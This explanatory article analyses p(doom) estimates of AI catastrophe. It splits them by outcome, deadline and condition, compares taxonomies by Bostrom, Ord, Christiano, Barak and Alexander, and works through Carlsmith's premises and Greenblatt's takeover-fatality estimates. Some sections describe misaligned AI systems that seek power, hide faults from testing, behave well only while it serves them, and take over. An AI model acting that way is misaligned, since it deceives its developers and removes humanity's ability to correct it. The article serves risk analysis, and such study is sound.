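# The probability of AI catastrophe, divided by type of outcome and conditional on AI progress and a pause

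## What does p(doom) measure, and why divide it?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring disaster on humanity. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, probably in 2009. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. By October 2026, it was "suddenly mainstream", as Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*.

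P(doom) measures how strongly a person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of civilisations that built advanced AI and then survived or perished. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method for estimating it. Each person judges how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and how well governments will cope. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of disaster as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Researchers disagree about whether such estimates deserve any weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reject them as a guide for governments, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts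 that expert guesses may be the best evidence available and recommends using other tools as well.

Quoted values of p(doom) cover almost the whole scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to explain why the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe a hundred times smaller. The same article gives estimates of around 20% for Elon Musk, 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. However, Amodei's estimate is for "a catastrophic outcome", and some people use "doom" to mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation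 or the loss of human control over society. It is therefore hard to tell from the numbers alone whether Musk, Hinton and Amodei disagree.

### The missing outcome, deadline and condition

A p(doom) estimate is ambiguous unless the speaker names the outcome, the date by which it would happen, and any assumptions about the world in the meantime. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the meanings people give the term: AI kills us within five to ten years; AI kills us within 80 to 200 years; we die soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI able to do most human work); or we die soon after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A person can consistently assign these very different probabilities.

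Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary with the outcome being forecast, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 3% for AI reducing the human population below 5,000, which the tournament treated as extinction. Forecasts are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they assessed.

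The choice of deadline changes the figure at least as much. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that even people sceptical of AI risk saw a 30% chance of catastrophic AI outcomes over 1,000 years.

A deadline can also change when someone repeats an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this more than 10% likely "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence correctly but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% over the first four, so the changed deadline more than doubles the implied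 risk by 2030.

When people repeat an estimate, they most easily drop its conditions, since these sit in a subordinate clause. Futurism quotes Paul Christiano, who once led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, as putting the chance of doom at about 50/50 once AI systems have reached human level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano at about 50%, without mentioning human-level AI. The two figures are the same for someone who is sure that human-level AI is coming, but they can be far apart for someone who doubts it.

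Among AI experts who took part in both the XPT and a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% in the tournament and 6% in the follow-up, which asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. These medians come from only 21 to 23 experts. The follow-up question also did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so the AGI assumption may not explain the whole increase.

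### Four terms that overlap

The outcome is the hardest of the three gaps to fill, because the usual meanings of "doom" overlap. A commenter under the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term could refer to AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover, or the loss of all value.

*Existential catastrophe* is the broadest term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which readers cite in the discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, covers anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, a future in which everyone lives comfortably can be an existential catastrophe if it rules out most of what humanity might have become.

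*Extinction* is narrower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living human, whereas the XPT's threshold of 5,000 allows a few survivors.

*Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki add that there must be no realistic way to regain that control, and that people may still be alive and prosperous. *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover disempowers humanity, but people could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions until they cannot take them back.

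Some imagined futures show where the terms meet and part:

| Future | Extinction | AI takeover | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and kill everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI systems seize control for good, and people live on in comfort | no | yes | yes | yes |
| People delegate decisions bit by bit and can never reclaim them | no | no | yes | yes |
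| A human group uses AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone | yes | no | no | yes |
| A war fought with AI kills a tenth of humanity, and the survivors rebuild | no | no | no | no |

The last row describes hundreds of millions of deaths, but humanity could recover from a loss on that scale. It recovered from the Black Death, which may have killed about a tenth of the world's people.

Adding the probabilities of overlapping outcomes counts some futures twice. Suppose someone gives 10% to takeover and 6% to extinction, and 4 percentage points of each are for futures with both. The chance of at least one is 10 + 6 − 4 = 12%, but adding the two numbers gives 16%. Adding is safe only when the categories form a partition, meaning that every possible future falls into exactly one category, and building one for AI outcomes is a separate problem.

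People can also misunderstand each other when they don't say which outcomes p(doom) includes. In an imagined exchange from the same discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Bob tells Alice that his figure is about 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. His figure excludes disempowerment, which he thinks is 95% likely and is willing to accept. Alice leaves believing that he thinks disempowerment is 5% likely.

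David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, ran a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum to find out how common such misunderstandings might be. The forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. The poll listed eleven scenarios, from a suffering catastrophe to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown, and asked for the mildest one that counts as doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life given AGI, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, from at most seven answers. Because the typical respondent did not count disempowerment as doom, Denkenberger put the median p(doom) at 15% too. Someone who gave the median estimate for both outcomes and counted disempowerment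 as doom would have a p(doom) of 30%.

The poll is a very poor measure of opinion. Its respondents were self-selected, on a site where AI risk is a constant subject, and two or three more of them could have moved any of the medians. It is useful as an example of how changing a definition can double a number without any change in underlying beliefs.

### Conditional probability

The condition can be handled more exactly. Write D for a disaster with a stated outcome and deadline, and M for a milestone, meaning a stated level of AI ability. The conditional probability of D given M, written P(D|M), is the probability of D among only those possible futures in which M happens:

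P(D|M) = P(D and M) / P(M)

Every future either contains M or does not, so the disaster futures split into two groups with nothing in common, and their probabilities add up. This is the law of total probability:

P(D) = P(D|M) P(M) + P(D|not M) P(not M)

The total is an average of the two conditional estimates, in which each counts in proportion to how likely its branch is.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, and 2% if it is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant. Suppose Ada and Ben both accept these numbers and, for simplicity, count any progress short of "rapid" as slow. Ada thinks rapid progress is 80%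 likely, and Ben thinks it is 20% likely.

- Ada: 10% × 0.8 + 2% × 0.2 = 8.4%
- Ben: 10% × 0.2 + 2% × 0.8 = 3.6%

Ada's p(doom) is more than twice Ben's, even though they agree on how dangerous AI is in each world. The 4.8-point gap is the difference in their expectations about progress (0.6) times the difference progress makes to the risk (8 points). If M made no difference to the risk, the second factor would be zero, and splitting the estimate on M would explain nothing.

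Conversely, equal totals can hide disagreement. Carla thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and accepts the survey's estimates of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so her total is 6%. Dev thinks rapid progress is only 20% likely but estimates 22% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, so Dev's total is also 6%. If progress turns out to be rapid by 2030, Ada and Ben will both say 10%, despite their very different totals. Carla will also say 10%, but Dev will say 22%. Nobody could predict these answers from the four totals alone, which is the main reason for dividing them.

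### Who makes the forecasts in LEAP and the XPT

The 10% and 2% come from the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* breaks these down into 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their answers. For uncertain quantities, they give a range as well as a middle value. Because the same people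 return, researchers can follow how individuals change their minds, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies as an advantage over one-off surveys.

LEAP's 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 is a forecast of a vote share, so using it as P(M) in the formula above would be a mistake. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the closest description of the world. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it corrected its wording after readers raised this objection.

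The XPT was a single event that ran from June to October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

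Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may come from who signed up.

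## How can bad outcomes be sorted into categories?

Bad outcomes from AI can differ in how many people die, how quickly the harm comes, whether anyone can undo it, who holds control afterwards, and who gets hurt. These dimensions can vary almost independently. For example, a war fought with AI weapons might kill a billion people within weeks but leave the survivors free to rebuild, while an AI takeover might kill nobody but be permanent. Any classification has to put some dimensions ahead of others, and the main classifications in use differ mostly in which dimensions come first.

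*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk affects one person, a local population, or all of humanity. Intensity is how badly it affects each person in that group. People can recover from or cope with an "endurable" harm, while a "terminal" harm kills or permanently cripples them. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories. For example, car theft is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, though it would be terminal for many of the people it persecuted.

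*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this bar is "unnecessarily high" and relegates violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, but he also called the world wars "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. His reason is that an existential catastrophe also destroys the future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history. People who share that view can focus mostly on dividing up the global, terminal box, while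 others will also want categories for the harms outside it.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, borrowing two of the names from a T. S. Eliot poem:

- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunch:** human life continues, but people can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with technologically enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans.
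- **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

AI appears in several of these categories. Bostrom classes a superintelligence with badly chosen goals as a bang if it wipes out humankind, and as a shriek if it takes over and imposes those goals on a surviving world. He also counts as a shriek a small group that controls the first superintelligence and runs the world by the group's own values. His main whimper also involves machine minds, which can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could quickly favour the ones that spend nothing on play or on anything else people care about.

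Bostrom proposed estimating humanity's chances by giving each way of failing a probability, adding these up, and subtracting the total from one. (He thought it misguided to put the total for all causes, including those unrelated to AI, below 25%.) This method only works if the categories don't overlap and together cover every way of failing. Each of his four classes includes a catch-all for "something unforeseen", but some outcomes still fit none of them. For example, humanity could dwindle to extinction over two centuries without ever becoming posthuman. That would be too slow for a bang, a crunch requires survivors, and the other two classes require posthumanity.

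The 2013 version closes this gap by dropping speed as a criterion. It sorts outcomes by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. The four classes are human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching maturity; permanent stagnation, in which it survives but never reaches maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

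This scheme creates two difficulties for forecasting AI outcomes. First, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, so a future with no living humans does not necessarily count as "human extinction". Second, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, unlike extinction and stagnation, require a judgement about what is valuable. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently.

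*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a simpler division, based on what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. These are easy to tell apart, but a future in which AI systems permanently rule over people who live pleasantly fits none of them well, because Ord describes the third as having "little or no value".

### Christiano's whimper and bang

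In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano used Bostrom's terms "whimper" and "bang" with different meanings. In the whimper, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low reported crime rate, and people gradually lose any real ability to influence society's direction. In the bang, AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as this serves them. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and people permanently lose control.

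Bostrom's whimper happens to a posthuman civilisation and may take a very long time, whereas Christiano's could happen to people much like those alive today. Bostrom uses "bang" to mean extinction. Christiano's bang probably involves a great deal of destruction, but it differs from an ordinary accident or war because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people cannot get rid of them. He adds that much the same could happen without bloodshed, for instance if military leaders gave an order and found that nobody carried it out.

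Christiano's "whimper" scenario can also quickly turn into his "bang" scenario. Since both can happen in the same future, adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. Below, "whimper" means a lasting loss of human influence or welfare that comes gradually, without one decisive disaster.

### Sorting by cause

Another approach is to sort disasters by what brings them about. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagined that the arrival of AGI had gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asked how it could have happened. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes five families of scenario:

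- **Catastrophic misuse:** people use AI to cause a national or global disaster, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Misalignment and loss of control:** AI systems disempower people or harm them on a large scale.
- **Concentration of power:** a few people gain control of a democratic country, through extreme inequality or by using AI to make it authoritarian.
- **Geopolitical shift:** AI gives authoritarian countries power over democracies.
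- **"Hot mess":** things go very badly through a combination of many factors, with no single event or cause to blame.

Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" like the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, voters blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, so the most capable systems run only inside AI companies and security agencies. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

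This story involves some misuse, some misaligned AI and a lot of geopolitics. Barak says that his families can overlap, and he doesn't give probabilities for them. His guess about the hot mess partly reflects how broadly he defines it. Large disasters usually have several causes, so a category for disasters with several causes will include many of them.

The families are more useful for comparing remedies. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse, but it would also concentrate power. Barak separates these two dangers so that people can see the conflict before choosing a policy.

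Bad outcomes can be sorted by cause. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* describes an online tree that does this, built by a group led by Sean Herrington at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. At each fork, the branches cover every case without overlapping. The first fork separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. The next divides by whether the danger comes from one dominant AI or several. If it comes from one, the tree divides again by whether that AI has an internal model of the catastrophe, and then by whether it expects to cause one. Users choose the danger and the timeframe and enter their own probabilities, and the site calculates a total from them.

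Having to fill every branch helped the group notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster, and had hardly considered well-meaning AI systems that make terrible mistakes. They now think such mistakes are considerably more likely than they did before. Several readers replied that the last two forks were irrelevant to their own estimates. They wanted forks for how fast AI improves, how hard it is to align, and whether governments act. Categories can therefore cover every outcome without overlapping and still miss the points on which people disagree.

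*AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, and uses them to make rough estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

### Christiano's numbers for 2023

Overlapping categories do the most damage once they have numbers attached. In 2023 Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his p(doom) by answering several versions of the question. He gave three main figures:

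- **AI takeover: 22%.** Of this, 15 points are for AI systems that humans build, and 7 are for smarter systems that those AI systems build later.
- **Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** "Powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- **Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can reverse.

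The three figures add up to 88%, but Christiano's chance of at least one of these outcomes is 46%, because the third figure already contains the other two. His components can be rearranged into futures that don't overlap:

| Future | Probability | Headline figures that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over, and most people die within ten years | 11% | takeover, deaths, damage |
| AI takes over, and most people are still alive after ten years | 11% | takeover, damage |
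| No takeover, but most people die within ten years | 9% | deaths, damage |
| Neither of these, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% | damage |
| None of these | 54% | none |

Adding the headline figures counts the first row three times and the next two rows twice.

The table slightly simplifies Christiano's views. His takeover figure had no deadline, though he told a reader that almost all of the risk fell within the ten years. He also acknowledged treating the death of most people without a takeover as roughly equivalent to extinction. If the survivors could rebuild, some of the 9% would not belong under irreversible damage. He warned readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

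Even so, the division clears up a misunderstanding. One reader had believed that Christiano's p(doom) was closer to 20% than to 50%. Both figures are fair summaries of his view, since he gives about 20% to most people dying and 46% to humanity losing a good future. He also wouldn't attribute all of the 46% directly to AI. For example, if AI sped up change and some other technology then killed everyone, he wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI".

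Another reader divided the outcomes differently, giving 31% to doom, 36% to a fine outcome, and 33% to futures that didn't fit any of the categories. Leaving a third unclassified may be candid, but it makes the other two figures hard to use. If half of the unclassified futures were disasters, this reader's p(doom) would be about 48%.

### Alexander's division

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts bad outcomes into two categories that don't overlap. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that they, or something else that goes wrong along the way, permanently curtail human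 potential.

The 30% applies only to the 80% of futures in which humanity escapes elimination, so it adds 24 percentage points:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44

The 20% and 30% estimates combine to a 44% chance of a bad outcome, not 50%, because one of them applies only if the other outcome doesn't happen. The remaining 56% covers everything from a mediocre future to a wonderful one.

Alexander uses "p(doom)" for the first 20%, but someone with the same beliefs who followed Ord's definition of existential catastrophe would report about 44%. Alexander's probability of extinction is between the two, because the second group includes AI systems that are only partly misaligned and regimes with abhorrent values, but it also includes nuclear war and a biological weapon that kills everyone.

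Alexander's total is close to Christiano's 46%, but Christiano's figure covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while Alexander's has no end date and assumes that some AI passes the point of no return.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that life in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living it. He thinks half of those futures would not look like utopia to us, for example because entertainment keeps people very happy while they give up important parts of the human condition. Some of these might also count as permanently curtailed, which would put them in both the 40% and the 44%. His probability for futures in between could therefore be higher than the remaining 16%.

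### A rule that puts each future in one class

Alexander's method can be made general by arranging the classes in order and giving each one only the futures that the earlier classes leave over. Choose a date, such as the end of 2100, and take the first description on this list that fits:

1. **Extinction:** AI has caused the death of every human.
2. **Mass death:** AI has caused the death of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period.
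3. **Lasting loss:** because of AI, most people have lost their influence over the future, or much of their welfare, with no realistic prospect of getting it back.
4. **Concentrated harm:** AI has caused grave harm limited to one place, group or period, from which civilisation can recover.
5. **None of these.**

Each future goes in the first class on the list whose description it matches, regardless of the order in which events happen. The fifth class contains every future that matches none of the first four descriptions. Each future therefore falls in exactly one class, and the five probabilities must add up to 100%. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ stand for the first three descriptions, the probability of the third class is P(E₃ and not E₁ and not E₂).

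The rule can only partly sort an existing forecast such as Christiano's. His 20% for the death of most people belongs entirely to the first two classes, because if more than half of humanity dies within ten years, more than a tenth must die in at least one of the two five-year halves. Most of the other 26 percentage points belong to lasting loss, though a takeover that killed a third of humanity would count as mass death. The remaining 54% could belong to either of the last two classes, because he gives no estimate of concentrated harm.

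The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction is a catastrophe when it comes early, so the date matters. Without one, a forecaster would have to put every future in which AI contributes to humanity's end, however distant, in the first class.

Suppose a small group uses AI to seize a large country in a coup in 2040 and kills few people. If the regime falls in 2060 and the country recovers, the future goes into class 4. If the group has extended its rule to the whole world by 2100 and nobody has a realistic prospect of removing it, the future goes into class 3. If resistance leads to a war that kills a fifth of humanity within five years, the future goes into class 2, even though it began with a coup.

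The difficult part is deciding whether the loss is lasting. Greaves notes that people living just after an AI-aided totalitarian takeover of the world could not be certain that it was permanent. One critic of Christiano's division imagined a dictator who rules with the help of AI for a thousand years and then loses power, which would be bad but not irreversible. The phrase "no realistic prospect" means that outcomes are classified by how they look on the chosen date, so some regimes placed in class 3 will later turn out to have been temporary.

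A pandemic that killed 9% of humanity would cause about 750 million deaths at today's population, roughly ten times as many as the Second World War. If civilisation recovered, the rule would put this outcome in class 4. "Concentrated" is an odd word for a disaster that reaches every country, and the pandemic qualifies only because its harm is limited in time. A pandemic that killed 11% would be in class 2. Any threshold puts some similar disasters in different classes, so a forecast for class 4 is hard to interpret unless the forecaster also says how much of it comes from disasters just below the threshold. If 9% died and civilisation never recovered, the outcome would move up to class 3.

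**Slow disempowerment that ends in extinction.** Suppose people gradually hand over decisions to AI, lose the ability to take them back around 2070, and die out in 2130. This future belongs in class 3 in a forecast for the end of 2100, but in class 1 in a forecast for 2150. The class 1 label doesn't show that the extinction began with a gradual loss of control, so anyone who wants to know how often gradual decline leads to disaster has to record the route separately.

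### Events and end states

The five classes describe the state of the world on a certain date, taking into account what has happened by then. Many discussions of AI risk mix such end states with events that could happen on the way to any of them. In Barak's example, the terrorist attack does limited damage but could help cause a world war. A harmless event could also lead to a bad end state. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road leads, through an unpredictable chain of events, to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later.

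Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. A warning shot can come before a good ending or a bad one, so adding its probability to his 20% for elimination and 24% for curtailed potential would wrongly leave only 6% for everything else.

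Suppose, for simplicity, that every warning shot does grave but limited harm, that no other limited disasters happen, and that warning shots are equally common before good and bad endings. Half of the 44% with bad endings would then include a warning shot, which is 22%, and so would half of the other 56%, which is 28%. The chance that a limited disaster happens at some point would be 50%, but only the 28% could fall into class 4, because in the other 22% something worse follows. (Alexander himself expects warning shots to be more common in worlds that turn out well, which would make the 28% larger.)

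A hospital planner preparing for an AI-assisted attack needs the 50%, since the hospital must cope with the attack regardless of what happens decades later. Someone dividing up p(doom) needs the 28%, because using the 50% would count some futures twice. If a survey question about "a major AI disaster" doesn't specify which probability it means, the answers will be a mixture of the two.

### Where power seizure belongs

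Many sets of categories have no clear place for power seizure, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. If a survey asks only about deaths, a power seizure that kills no one doesn't count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's shrieks include power seizure, but they also include rule by a flawed superintelligence, so we can't tell from the probability of a shriek whether people or machines would be in charge.

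Alexander's division puts the outcomes of successful coups in two categories. A regime with abhorrent values belongs to his 24%. However, he thinks that after most successful coups "things probably go fine", because a dictator who was completely secure in a world of abundance would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. Those futures presumably fall in his other 56%. Barak, by contrast, does not consider a future under a small group of unelected people a good one, even if everyone is well off.

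Under the first-match rule, a lasting seizure of power over the whole world goes into class 3 unless it fits an earlier class. This holds even if the ruler is kind, because most people would have lost their influence over the future. Under this rule, Alexander's total of 44% would rise by whatever probability he gives to harmless dictatorships. Class 3 also includes AI takeover and gradual drift, so the rule alone doesn't give a separate probability for power seizure.

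A forecaster can solve this by adding a second label to each future that records who holds control on the chosen date: people in general, a small group, AI systems, or nobody. If 1% of all futures combine mass death with control by a small group, and another 5% combine lasting loss with control by a small group, then the probability of power seizure is 6%. The five original classes still add up to 100%.

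*Concentrated harm* is grave harm that stays limited, whoever is in power, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down one country's hospitals for a month. It differs from Barak's "concentration of power," which means power held by a few people and can affect everyone on Earth. If a few people use AI to rule the world permanently, that is a power seizure, even if nobody dies.

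## How likely is extinction or mass death?

Most estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, or a large share of humanity, concern one chain of events. In it, developers build capable AI systems that make plans and pursue goals. Some are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. These misaligned systems gain power, because power is useful for almost any goal. People notice too late or can't agree on what to do, so they fail to correct the systems, and mass death or extinction follows.

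AI could also cause mass death without taking over, for example if people used it as a weapon in a war or to cause a pandemic. In 2023, Christiano put the probability that most people die without an AI takeover at 9%. The most detailed calculations are about takeover, but many of them don't estimate how likely a takeover is to cause mass death, which is needed to turn a forecast of takeover into a forecast of deaths.

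### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of the chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in April 2021). The report concerns what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

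Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, and Carlsmith reported them in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The "running product" columns show the probability that every premise so far is true.

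| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
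| 4. Some seek power in harmful ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought that training might remove most harmful power-seeking and that ordinary testing would expose many faults. But a system might hide its faults, and a company under pressure from competitors might release it despite them. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is far less severe than humanity losing control of the world. He thought people might respond properly after a disaster of that size, but that this was "far from certain".

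His total of about 5% is out of date, since he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had thought he might add a percentage point or two to the original figure for routes that don't fit all six premises, and optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave a range from about 1% to 40%.

None of the six premises mentions death. The fifth is about control, and the sixth is a value judgement about a future without human control. But Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5% beside the XPT's forecasts of extinction, and the product of his probabilities for the first four premises, rounded to 14%, beside its forecasts of the death of more than a tenth of humanity. A trillion dollars of damage can involve few deaths or none. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and the pandemic killed well under 1% of the world's people.

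The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the last three premises. They think the first three are twice as likely to hold as he did (42% against 21%), but their answers imply only a 0.5% chance that the other three then hold, compared with 25% for his. Part of this difference is moral, since they put only 40% on permanent disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, their total would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their direct estimate that all six premises are true was 1%, several times the product of their separate answers, which shows a problem with multiplying estimates for each premise. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards them, but not heavily, because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

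### From takeover to death

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people then living will die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction is around 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he got the numbers.

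He sees three reasons why a takeover might kill people, the largest being industrial expansion. AI systems that had all the power and no reason to keep people alive would build factories and power plants until they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, killing everyone as a side effect.

However, such systems would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might therefore be enough for them to spare us. AI systems could develop that preference in training, or other powerful beings who care about humans, such as aliens, could offer them something in return for sparing us.

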